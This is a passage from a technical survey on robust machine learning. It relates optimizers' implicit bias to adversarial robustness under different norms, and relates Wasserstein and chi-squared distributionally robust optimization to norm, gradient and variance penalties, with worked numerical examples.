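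Each classifier is the best against one attack. The positions of the data points determine the radius, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

An explicit penalty can also find these classifiers. Faghri and colleagues use a theorem by Rosset and colleagues, which shows that the minimizers of the average loss plus λ‖w‖ converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin in that norm as λ shrinks to zero. Maximal robustness on separable data therefore requires a tiny penalty, which only has to break the tie between classifiers that all fit perfectly. On non-separable data, a larger penalty corresponds to a larger budget. These results concern the training points, and a new input may lie much closer to the boundary.

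### Optimizers that act like penalties

Even without a penalty, training ends with one of the many classifiers that fit the data. An optimizer's tendency to favour certain solutions is called its implicit bias. With the exponential loss, e^(−s), or the logistic loss, the training loss on separable data approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the direction in which they grow determines the classifier.

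Steepest descent is a family of optimizers that take the step which lowers the loss fastest for its size. The choice of norm for measuring the step gives three familiar methods:

- Under l2, the step follows the gradient, which is ordinary gradient descent.
- Under l-infinity, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is sign gradient descent.
- Under l1, only the weight with the largest gradient moves, which is coordinate descent.

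In the two-point example, the gradient always lies along (2, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along (2, 1), sign gradient descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0), which are the directions of the three classifiers in the table. More generally, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for any separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent converges to the largest margin measured with its own norm of the weights.

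Faghri and colleagues combine this theorem with the result on maximal robustness to conclude that gradient descent yields maximal robustness to l2 changes, sign gradient descent to l1 changes, and coordinate descent to l-infinity changes. Sign gradient descent guards against l1 attacks because it changes every weight by the same amount in each step, which keeps the largest weight small.

The architecture also matters, even when the model is linear in its inputs. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, the overall weights are the convolution of two sets of parameters. Gradient descent on those parameters favours overall weights whose Fourier coefficients (the strengths of their different frequencies) have a small l1 norm. The dual threat model limits the largest Fourier coefficient of the change to the input, so an attack can succeed only if it exceeds the network's radius in at least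 one frequency. Faghri and colleagues built an attack under this limit that also worked against deep image classifiers.

Experiments tested the predictions on synthetic data with 100 features, drawn from a normal distribution and labelled by a random linear rule. The training sets had between about 3 and 100 points, so the ratio of features to points ranged from 1 to 32. Over three random seeds and 10,000 training steps, the predicted optimizer and the matching explicit penalty found the most robust classifier for each attack. Adversarial training matched both when given the maximal radius, which a user would normally have to search for. The methods differed more when there were fewer training points. The convolutional network approached its predicted solution slowly.

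In a rough calculation for a single training point from the same distribution, the classifier found by coordinate descent would withstand l-infinity changes up to a radius equal to the point's largest absolute feature, typically about 2.7. The radius would be about 1.25 for gradient descent and about 0.8 for sign gradient descent.

These guarantees describe the limit of training, which can take many steps to approach. For gradient descent, the gap to the largest margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The theorem also leaves out the constant b, so users have to centre the data first or treat b as the weight of an additional input that is always 1.

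### The cost of a mismatched norm

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values. If a linear classifier gives them equal weights with an l2 norm of 1, the l1 norm of the weights is √3072, or about 55, so an l-infinity attack lowers a score about 55 times as much as an l2 attack of the same radius. A training point that is safe up to an l2 radius of 0.5 is safe only up to an l-infinity radius of about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

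The two attacks are not equally large, since an l-infinity radius of ε permits changes with an l2 length of up to 55ε. In practice, neither an l2 penalty nor gradient descent favours weights with a low l1 norm over others of the same l2 length. If all the weight were on a single input, the l1 and l2 norms would both be 1 and the two attacks would do the same damage.

Tsilivis and colleagues study how this mismatch affects robust test error. Their bound on that error includes a term that is proportional to the attack radius and falls with the square root of the number of training examples. For l-infinity attacks, limiting the l2 norm of the weights rather than the l1 norm multiplies this term by √d, where d is the number of input features. With 3,072 features, this factor is about 55, and offsetting it through more data alone would take 3,072 times as many examples.

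That comparison assumes that a good classifier has the same size in both norms, which holds only if few inputs matter. When many inputs matter, a good classifier needs a large l1 norm, and the advantage of the l1 limit can disappear. If the true rule uses most inputs but each example has only a few non-zero inputs, the l2 limit gives the better bound even against l-infinity attacks. The dual norm is therefore a sensible default, but not always the best choice for accuracy under attack.

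Adversarial training doesn't remove the optimizer's own preference. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, on data separable under attack, steepest descent converges to the classifier that minimizes

‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖∗

among those that fit the training points. The first norm belongs to the optimizer and the second is the dual of the attack norm. The weight λ grows with the radius, and at the largest radius for which the classes remain separable, all the optimizers agree.

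In one set of simulations with linear models, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalized about equally well in ordinary training when the inputs and the true rule were both dense. With adversarial training against l-infinity changes, coordinate descent did better. Its advantage exceeded 20 percentage points when there were few training examples, which was more than the bounds predicted. With sparse inputs and a dense rule, coordinate descent did not always outperform gradient descent.

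Reparameterizing the model can correct the mismatch without changing the optimizer. Tsilivis and colleagues write each weight as a difference of two squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and run gradient descent on u and v. Gradient descent favours a small sum of squares of its parameters. For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two parameters is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. Summed over all weights, this gives the l1 norm of w. They prove convergence only to stationary points of the resulting l1 minimization problem, but in their simulations the method generalized much better than gradient descent on w itself.

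The pairings between optimizers and attacks don't transfer directly to nonlinear networks. The linear theory pairs sign gradient descent with l1 attacks, but in a network with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under l-infinity changes of up to 0.2, sign gradient descent beat gradient descent by 4.11 percentage points of robust test accuracy.

### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Most large models are trained with other optimizers, and several papers from 2024 to 2026 identify which margin these optimizers favour. The papers describe margins of the weights, so the last column of the table is an inference from the duality result, not a finding about attacks.

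| Optimizer and conditions | Norm of the weights it favours | Attack implied |
|---|---|---|
| Adam on all the data, no stability constant, decaying steps | l-infinity | l1 |
| Adam on all the data, positive stability constant, after very long training | l2 | l2 |
| Adam on one example at a time | depends on the data | l2 for some datasets, no fixed norm in general |
| AdamW | l-infinity, below a fixed limit | l1 |
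| Muon with exact orthogonalization | spectral | nuclear norm, for matrix inputs |
| Muon with a fixed number of approximate steps | Frobenius | l2 |

(In these papers, an "l-infinity margin" is a score divided by the l-infinity norm of the weights, so it measures distance to the boundary in l1.)

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign gradient descent. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that Adam maximizes the l-infinity margin with several classes, as earlier work had found for two. With two classes, maximizing this margin also maximizes robustness to l1 perturbations. With more, an l1 perturbation of size ε can shift the difference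 between two class scores by up to 2ε times the largest weight, so the margin guarantees a safe radius, but maximizing the margin may not maximize that radius.

Practical versions of Adam add a small stability constant to the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the denominator barely varies and Adam behaves like gradient descent. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculated that, with steps that shrink as 1/√t, this change takes a number of iterations proportional to the square of log(1/constant). The classifier is still close to the best l-infinity margin then, because its weights are already large and small steps barely change their direction. It gets closer to the best l2 margin than any l-infinity solution only after a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/constant.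 For a model trained for a realistic time, an l1 attack is therefore the better guess for the perturbation it resists.

That guess assumes every step uses the whole training set. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step. Adam's denominator then averages the squared gradients of single examples, which can be large even where the gradients cancel out over the dataset. In their clearest case, all of an example's features have the same absolute value, so the denominator is the same for every weight and Adam converges to the l2 max-margin solution. On other data, the norm depends on the dataset. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its l-infinity bias at any batch size if the averaging is slow enough.

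The learning rate can also affect the bias. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, find that a linear model trained with a constant rate keeps the l-infinity bias, provided the gradient direction converges and none of its entries vanishes. For linear networks with more than two layers, they prove that Adam with a constant rate does not always favour any one norm, because the final direction depends on the starting weights.

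AdamW applies weight decay as a separate step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that the optimizer can converge only to stationary points of the training loss under a limit on the l-infinity norm of the weights. A sign-like step moves a weight by the learning rate η, and decay of strength λ pulls it back by ηλ|w|, so the weight can't settle beyond 1/λ. With a decay of 0.1, no weight of a linear classifier exceeds 10 in absolute value, and an l1 change of size ε moves the score by at most 10ε. Unlike the margin results, this bound is known before training. It is weak against dense changes, since with 3,072 inputs an l-infinity change of size ε could move the score by as much as 30,720ε.

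Muon updates weight matrices. It keeps the singular directions of each gradient matrix but sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent, the same update without momentum, maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm of the weights, which is their largest singular value. If the input is also a matrix, such as a greyscale image, the dual attack limits the sum of the singular values of the change. The most damaging change then repeats a single pattern across the rows with varying strength. If the input is a vector and the weight matrix has one row per class, the spectral norm instead bounds the damage from l2 changes, to within a factor of √2.

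Exact orthogonalization takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon approximates it with five steps of a polynomial iteration and adds a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that any fixed number of steps with a positive constant leads to the Frobenius margin instead, as gradient descent does. As with Adam, the update is almost proportional to the gradient when the gradient is much smaller than the constant. In one of the paper's examples, which uses the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the exact method favours diagonal weights of 1/3 and 1/3, and the practical one favours 0.4 and 0.2, the same numbers as in the two-point example above. The largest safe change, measured by the sum of singular values, is 3 for the exact method and 2.5 for the practical one.

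For the logistic loss, Wu and colleagues' proof requires a step size no larger than a multiple of the stability constant. With the default settings, no momentum and inputs of norm 1, this limit is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below practical learning rates. The condition for the exponential loss doesn't involve the constant and allows much larger steps. They also show how to recover the spectral margin for one choice of polynomial by letting the number of approximation steps grow with the logarithm of training time.

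## Wasserstein distance: penalties that guard against moved data

In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the opponent chooses a whole data distribution Q, and the training problem becomes

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

E_Q denotes the average over examples drawn from the distribution Q, and the uncertainty set U contains distributions close to the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share m of the data by a distance r adds m × r to the total.

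With four training examples, each carries a quarter of the probability. Moving one of them by 0.4 gives an average movement of 0.1, and so does moving all four by 0.1. The opponent can also split an example, leaving nine tenths of its probability in place and moving the last tenth ten times as far, for the same average. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution that the opponent can reach with an average movement of at most ρ. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* that under some other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the opponent can only reweight the observed examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include unobserved inputs.

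### Why the penalty is a norm of the weights

A linear classifier gives example i the score sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ). If the loss has Lipschitz constant K, it changes by at most K per unit of score; K is 1 for the hinge and logistic losses. Moving an input by r lowers its score by at most r‖w‖∗, so its loss rises by at most Kr‖w‖∗. Moving a share m of the data by r therefore raises the average loss by at most K‖w‖∗mr. The total of mr over all the opponent's moves is at most ρ, so the average loss rises by at most ρK‖w‖∗.

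The opponent can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a tiny share of the data very far. Suppose there is one training example with a score of 2 and a logistic loss of 0.127, the weights have norm 1, and the radius is 0.5.

| Share moved | Distance | New score of that share | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.074 |
| 1/10 | 5 | −3 | 0.419 | 0.292 |
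| 1/100 | 50 | −48 | 0.606 | 0.479 |
| 1/1,000 | 500 | −498 | 0.625 | 0.498 |

Every row costs 0.5. The logistic loss is nearly flat at a score of 2, but its slope approaches 1 at very negative scores, so almost all of a long move is on the steep part. In the limit,

worst-case average loss = average loss + ρK‖w‖∗

for every w. This is an exact equivalence, and the penalty weight is the radius when K = 1. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove it for any Lipschitz loss whose slope approaches K far from the data, even if the loss is not convex. Because the opponent can split points, the match is exact even for separable classes, unlike the shared-budget result for support vector machines.

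The distributions that make the equivalence exact place a tiny fraction of the data hundreds of units from the rest. No image can move that far, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show how to include such limits on the inputs. For piecewise linear losses, the problem remains convex but no longer reduces to a norm penalty. The plain penalty then gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and it can overstate that loss considerably.

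### The price of a wrong label

So far only inputs have moved. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let the opponent change labels, at a price κ per flipped label:

distance = ‖x − x′‖ + κ (if the labels differ)

If κ is infinite, no distribution in the ball contains a flipped label, and the problem is ordinary logistic regression with the penalty ρ‖w‖∗. Anyone who uses that penalty to guard against bad data therefore assumes that every recorded label is correct.

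With a finite price, the opponent divides its budget between moves and flips. Flipping a label turns a score of s into −s, which raises the logistic loss by exactly s, because log(1 + eˢ) − log(1 + e⁻ˢ) = s. Let αᵢ be the share of example i whose label the opponent flips. From the worst-case distribution that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive, the increase in the average loss is

ρ‖w‖∗ + max over α of (1/n) Σᵢ αᵢ(sᵢ − κ‖w‖∗)

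where each αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the flips cost no more than the budget, so (κ/n) Σᵢ αᵢ ≤ ρ. The first term is the usual penalty. The second is positive only if some sᵢ/‖w‖∗ exceeds κ, and this ratio is the example's distance from the decision boundary. The opponent gains by flipping labels only for correctly classified examples that lie farther than κ from the boundary, and it starts with the farthest.

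Suppose there are ten training examples, the weights have norm 1 and the radius is 0.1. Moving inputs can raise the average loss by at most 0.1. If flipping a label counts as moving a distance of 1, the opponent can instead flip one whole label. Flipping the label of an example with a score of 3 raises its loss from 0.05 to 3.05 and the average by 0.3. If a flip counts as a distance of 4, the same radius allows only a quarter of that flip, which raises the average by 0.075, less than the 0.1 from moving inputs. So for a given classifier, setting the flip distance anywhere above the distance from the decision boundary to the farthest correctly classified example has the same effect as making it infinite.

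Training against label flips discourages very confident predictions, even correct ones, because a wrong label does the most harm when the prediction is confident. In regression, κ multiplies the distance a target moves, and the penalty for the absolute error becomes ρ·max(‖w‖∗, 1/κ). Once the norm of the weights falls below 1/κ, shrinking them further gives no more protection, because moving the targets then increases the error more than moving the inputs would.

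Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested how the distance assigned to flipping a label affects accuracy on handwritten digits, using the hinge loss and three easily confused pairs (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9). They trained linear classifiers on 500 images at a time and averaged over 100 trials. Of five label-flip distances from 0.1 to infinity, 0.25 gave the best test accuracy at every radius, and accuracy stayed near its peak over a wider range of radii than with an infinite distance. In a second experiment, with nonlinear kernels and all settings chosen by cross-validation, a tunable distance raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On ten smaller datasets, with three norms each, it ranked test examples better than the ordinary penalty in 24 of 30 comparisons, usually by less than a point. These experiments measured performance on ordinary test data, so they are evidence that a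 finite label-flip distance helps generalization, but only indirect evidence that it protects against wrong labels.

### The square-root lasso

The squared error has no Lipschitz constant, since its slope grows with the error. If the opponent moves a share m of the data by ρ/m, the average distance moved is still ρ, but the average squared error rises roughly in proportion to m × (ρ/m)² = ρ²/m, which grows without limit as m shrinks. The worst case under this transport cost is therefore infinite for any model with non-zero weights.

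Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, charge for the square of the distance instead, which makes long moves as expensive as they are harmful. The opponent can't change the targets, and the average squared distance can be at most ρ². For every w,

worst-case root mean squared error = root mean squared error + ρ‖w‖∗

The proof follows the one for ridge and lasso. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound, and moving the data in proportion to the residuals attains it. With l-infinity distances between inputs, the penalty is ρ‖w‖₁, and the method is the square-root lasso. If the targets can also move by as much as any input, the penalty becomes ρ(‖w‖₁ + 1), but the added constant doesn't change the solution.

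A Wasserstein radius is easier to interpret than the column limits that also lead to the lasso. In the earlier example with residuals 3 and 4, the worst moves under the column limit are 0.3 and 0.4. Their root mean square is 0.35, and they are also the worst change in a Wasserstein ball of that radius. A column limit of c corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of c/√n, where n is the number of examples. Covering changes of 0.1 to every entry of 10,000 examples therefore takes a column limit of 10 but a Wasserstein radius of only 0.1. For the root mean squared error, a penalty weight of 0.1 protects against these changes however many examples there are.

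### Nonlinear models at small radii

For a nonlinear model, the slope of the loss varies with the input, and usually no simple penalty matches the worst case exactly. If the radius is small, though, the opponent moves each example very little, and only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input matters.

The result depends on how the cost grows with distance. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the distance and takes the p-th root, so the first-order version is the one for logistic regression and the second-order version is the one for the square-root lasso. As p grows, long moves become more expensive, and at p = ∞ only the longest move counts. Gao and colleagues prove that for smooth losses and p > 1, to first order,

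worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ρ × ((1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖∗^q)^(1/q), with q = p/(p − 1)

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss at example i. Suppose there are two examples, with gradients of size 1 and 7, and the radius is 0.01.

| Order | Moves | Average of the gradient sizes | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 0.01 and 0.01 | mean: 4 | 0.04 |
| p = 2 | 0.002 and 0.014 | root mean square: 5 | 0.05 |
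| p = 1 | 0 and 0.02 | maximum: 7 | 0.07 |

The row for p = 1 assumes that both examples move only a short distance, but a first-order opponent can also move a small fraction of an example's weight to a distant region where the loss is much higher. Gradients at the training points can therefore understate the first-order worst case. Gao and colleagues show that for Lipschitz losses this gap closes as the amount of data grows, provided that the data can fall anywhere.

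If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the formula's error shrinks with the square of the radius for orders of 2 and above. However, a gradient penalty can make a convex training problem non-convex. The worst-case loss stays convex, so the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) suggests using it in place of the penalty.

Bartl and colleagues show that robust training gains little when the radius is very small. As the radius grows from zero, the worst-case loss of the ordinary trained model initially rises at the same rate as that of the best robust model. If several models fit the data equally well, this holds for the one with the smallest gradient penalty. Robust training changes the parameters in proportion to the radius, but because the ordinary model already minimizes the ordinary loss, the benefit is typically proportional to the radius squared. *Higher-Order Sensitivity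 Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a related result by Fiechtner and Blanchet for an opponent who maximizes regret, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss possible on the same data. The first-order term is zero at the ordinary fit, so only a second-order expansion is informative.

For larger radii, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an upper bound for neural networks. With fixed labels, it adds ρK times the product of the layers' operator norms and the activation functions' Lipschitz constants. A layer's operator norm is the most it can stretch a change in its input. The bound holds at every radius but may be very loose. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers.

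### An average budget and a cap on every example

At p = ∞, each example can move at most ρ, regardless of how far the others move. The DRO problem is then exactly the min-max objective of adversarial training. The p = 1 ball of the same radius contains every distribution these attacks can produce, because if no example moves farther than ρ, the average move is at most ρ. It also contains distributions in which a few examples move much farther than ρ.

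This is why a norm penalty overstates the damage from a per-example attack, as it did for the hinge loss. In the logistic example above, the capped opponent raises the loss by 0.074, while the penalty is 0.5. An average budget suits data in which a few records may be badly wrong, for example because of a misplaced decimal point. A cap better describes an attacker who can alter any input but must keep each change small.

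Some methods use a soft cap, which puts no penalty on moves up to a distance δ and an increasing penalty on longer ones. The opponent leaves the δ-ball only if there is an especially harmful input just outside it. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) cites experiments in which soft caps made trained models more robust than hard caps did.

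Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, keep the hard cap but weaken the opponent in another way. To make the inner maximum easier to handle, they let the opponent choose a probability distribution over the ball around each example and charge it η times the divergence of that distribution from uniform noise. In one version, the loss on each example becomes a soft maximum over the ball:

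η log E[exp(ℓ(x + δ)/η)], with δ drawn uniformly from the ball

A small η brings this close to the true maximum, and a large η brings it close to the average loss under random noise. When ρ and η both shrink to zero, the penalty depends on their ratio:

- If η shrinks faster than ρ, the penalty is ρ times the average gradient norm, as in adversarial training.
- If ρ shrinks faster than η, the penalty for the soft maximum is ρ²/(2η) times the average variance of the gradient's component along a random direction in the ball.
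- If the ratio settles at a constant, the penalty lies between these two and approaches one or the other as the constant grows or shrinks.

For an l2 ball in d dimensions, that variance is the squared gradient norm divided by d + 2. For a colour image with 3,072 input values, the divisor is 3,074, so the second penalty is tiny unless the gradient is large. The three cases therefore lie between adversarial training and random noise under the same cap. Unlike a soft cap, they don't connect a cap with an average budget.

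### Choosing the radius from the sample size

The most direct way to set the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true loss with at least that probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the classical rule. If each example consists of m > 2 numbers and extreme values are rare enough, the probability that the true distribution lies farther than ρ from the training data is at most

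c₁ exp(−c₂nρᵐ)

for radii up to 1. The required radius therefore shrinks as n^(−1/m), and halving it takes 2ᵐ times as much data. This is 1,024 times as much for ten numbers per example, and for images it is out of the question. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown distribution. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that such radii can be far too cautious, but also that a radius chosen by rule of thumb loses the guarantee.

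A guarantee on the loss doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution, however. Blanchet and colleagues ask only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true coefficients would be the best fit, and they choose the smallest radius that achieves this with confidence 1 − α. For the square-root lasso with d features, they derive the penalty weight

λ = (π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n

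where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 100 features, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, λ is about 0.096. With 10,000 features it is about 0.126, so a hundred times as many features raises the radius by less than a third. In their experiments, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation without the repeated fitting. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also get a radius of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, by restricting the size of the weights, and *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) avoids the curse of dimensionality for broader classes of losses.

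All these radii shrink towards zero as the sample grows, because they only have to cover the difference between the sample and the population it came from, but a lasting change in the population doesn't shrink with them. Suppose that after training, a recalibrated instrument adds 0.05 to one feature of every input. With 10,000 examples, λ is 0.096 and a copy of the training data with this shift lies inside the ball. With a million examples, λ is 0.0096 and the shifted copy lies well outside. A user who follows the formula therefore gets less protection against this change with more data.

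Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make the same criticism of most existing guarantees, which in their view treat DRO as a tool against overfitting. They bound the excess loss on a new population at Wasserstein distance D from the old one. For ordinary training, the bound contains the term L × D, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and they show by example that this linear dependence on D is unavoidable. For DRO with radius r, the bound replaces D with D − r, or with zero if r is at least D. A second term, which reflects the added caution, grows with r. If D is 0.3, a radius of 0.1 cuts the shift term by a third, and raising the radius above 0.3 only increases the second term.

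Choosing r well therefore requires some knowledge of the shift, which the training data can't supply. Li and colleagues find that DRO works best when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, since the user can set the radius to that size. If the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss and minimizes how fast the loss can rise above it as the population moves away from the training data, so the user doesn't have to specify a largest shift.

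Adversarial training also needs a fixed radius, because attackers don't become weaker as the training set grows. Birrell and Shen prove that with a fixed radius, the lowest worst-case loss on the training data is close to the lowest worst-case loss on the population. For losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the probability that the training value is below the population value by more than a complexity term plus t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples and t = 0.02, this is about 0.0003. The complexity term depends on how flexible the model is and shrinks with more data under suitable conditions. More data makes the estimate of the worst-case loss more accurate, but the guarantee still covers only changes inside the chosen uncertainty set.

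## Variance penalties and anchor regression: reweighted and shifted populations

Wasserstein balls allow data points to move, but populations often change in a simpler way, when the same kinds of cases appear in new proportions. A clinic that mostly saw young patients may start to see mostly old ones. To model this, we let the opponent reweight the observed examples but not alter them. The matching regularizer penalizes how much the loss varies across examples.

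### Reweighting and the standard deviation of the loss

Take a fixed model whose losses on the n training examples are z₁, …, zₙ, with mean z̄ and standard deviation s. In ordinary training, every example has a relative weight of 1. The opponent changes this weight to 1 + uᵢ. No weight may be negative, the changes must sum to zero, and their root mean square may be at most r:

√((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ²) ≤ r

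The permitted distributions form a ball in the chi-squared divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions by the squared changes in relative weight. Because the changes sum to zero, the reweighted loss is

z̄ + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most rs. The opponent reaches this limit by setting uᵢ = r(zᵢ − z̄)/s, which raises the weight of each example in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the mean. Therefore

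worst-case average loss = average loss + r × standard deviation of the losses

provided that none of these weights is negative, which requires r ≤ s/(z̄ − smallest loss). Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give this derivation.

If the five losses are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, their mean is 4, their standard deviation is 2, and the formula is exact up to a radius of 2/3.

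| Radius r | Worst share of probability for each example | Mean + r × standard deviation | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0, 0.02, 0.15, 0.28, 0.54 | 6 | 5.90 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 8 | 7 |

At a radius of 1, the formula would give the first example a probability of −0.1. The opponent can't assign a negative probability, so the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. At a radius of 2, the opponent puts all the probability on the worst example, so a larger radius doesn't increase the worst-case loss.

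The equivalence is not exact, because the threshold depends on the losses and therefore on the model. But the error is small at small radii. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the formula overstates the worst case by at most r² times the range of the losses. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that other divergences give the same penalty to first order. In the example, the worst case over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.125, which corresponds to r = 0.5, is 4.99.

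Where the worst-case loss differs from the mean plus the standard deviation, the worst-case loss is the better training objective. Suppose the model improves on the first example, cutting its loss from 1 to 0. At r = 1, the mean plus the standard deviation rises from 6 to 6.12 because the losses are more spread out, while the worst-case loss stays at 5.90. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that, in general, the worst-case loss penalizes only downside risk. The worst-case loss is also convex whenever the original loss is, while minimizing a mean plus a variance can be NP-hard even for convex losses.

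The size of the radius depends on its purpose. Duchi and Namkoong want to reduce overfitting, so they use r = √(2ρ/n), where ρ sets the confidence level. With ρ = 2 and 10,000 examples, the radius is 0.02, which lets a subgroup that makes up half the data grow to 51%. A radius of 0.5 would let it grow to 75%. In their classification experiments, robust training did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

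The opponent cannot create an unseen input, whatever the radius. If the training data include nobody over 80, every distribution in the set gives people over 80 a probability of zero. A training image with one altered pixel also gets a probability of zero, so a variance penalty gives no guarantee against the small input changes that adversarial training defends against.

### Why reweighting adds little in classification

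For classifiers, the guarantee is weaker than it looks, even when the population changes only by reweighting. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that distributionally robust training tends to produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If a classifier's error rate is e, the standard deviation of its losses is √(e(1 − e)), and the worst-case error rate is

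e + r√(e(1 − e))

until it reaches 1. With r = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 25%, and 20% becomes 40%. The worst case depends on nothing but e and rises with it, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is simply the one with the lowest ordinary error. It doesn't matter which examples it gets wrong.

In practice, people train with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that a model flexible enough to represent any classifier can minimize the worst-case loss by making the best predictions for the training distribution. For limited models with a single output, they show that every stationary point of the reweighted problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, in the sense that the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic. The two methods can therefore produce different classifiers, but under mild conditions both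 still optimize for the training distribution. The steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers. With 10,000 examples and a radius of 0.5, a single mislabelled example can count as much as 51 ordinary ones.

In regression, by contrast, the training loss is usually the one that matters in use, so a lower worst-case squared error is a real gain. Outliers are still a problem, though.

### Reweighting whole groups

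Hu and colleagues argue that the collapse occurs because the opponent can weight every example separately. They propose sorting the training examples into groups, such as by class or by where they were collected, and letting the opponent change only the size of each group. The derivation above then applies to the groups' average losses, and the penalty is r times the standard deviation of those averages.

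Suppose two classifiers each have a 10% error rate on data in which one group makes up 80% and another 20%. Classifier A errs on 10% of each group, while classifier B errs on 5% of the large group and 30% of the small one. If the opponent can reweight single examples, both have a worst-case error of 25% at a radius of 0.5. If it can only resize the groups, the penalty is smaller for A, whose error stays at 10%, than for B, whose error rises to 15% as the small group grows from 20% to 40% of the population.

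Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear classifiers and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, averaging over 50 random splits of each dataset. In these three cases, the groups were the classes. Each cell gives the error on ordinary test data, then the error after the opponent has changed the class proportions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting examples | Reweighting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
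| Adult | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

On the first two datasets, group reweighting cut worst-case error by 11 to 14 percentage points and raised ordinary error by 3 to 5 points. On the third, it raised ordinary error by 7 points without reducing worst-case error. These tests used the same kind of shift as training, so they don't show what happens if the user chooses the wrong groups.

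Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the worst group. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, treat it as the worst case in a Kullback–Leibler ball over the group sizes. In their version, the training objective is the same kind of soft maximum that Wang and colleagues use, but taken over the groups:

τ log Σ_g p_g exp(ℓ_g/τ)

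where p_g is the share of group g, ℓ_g is its average loss, and a smaller τ puts more weight on the worst group.

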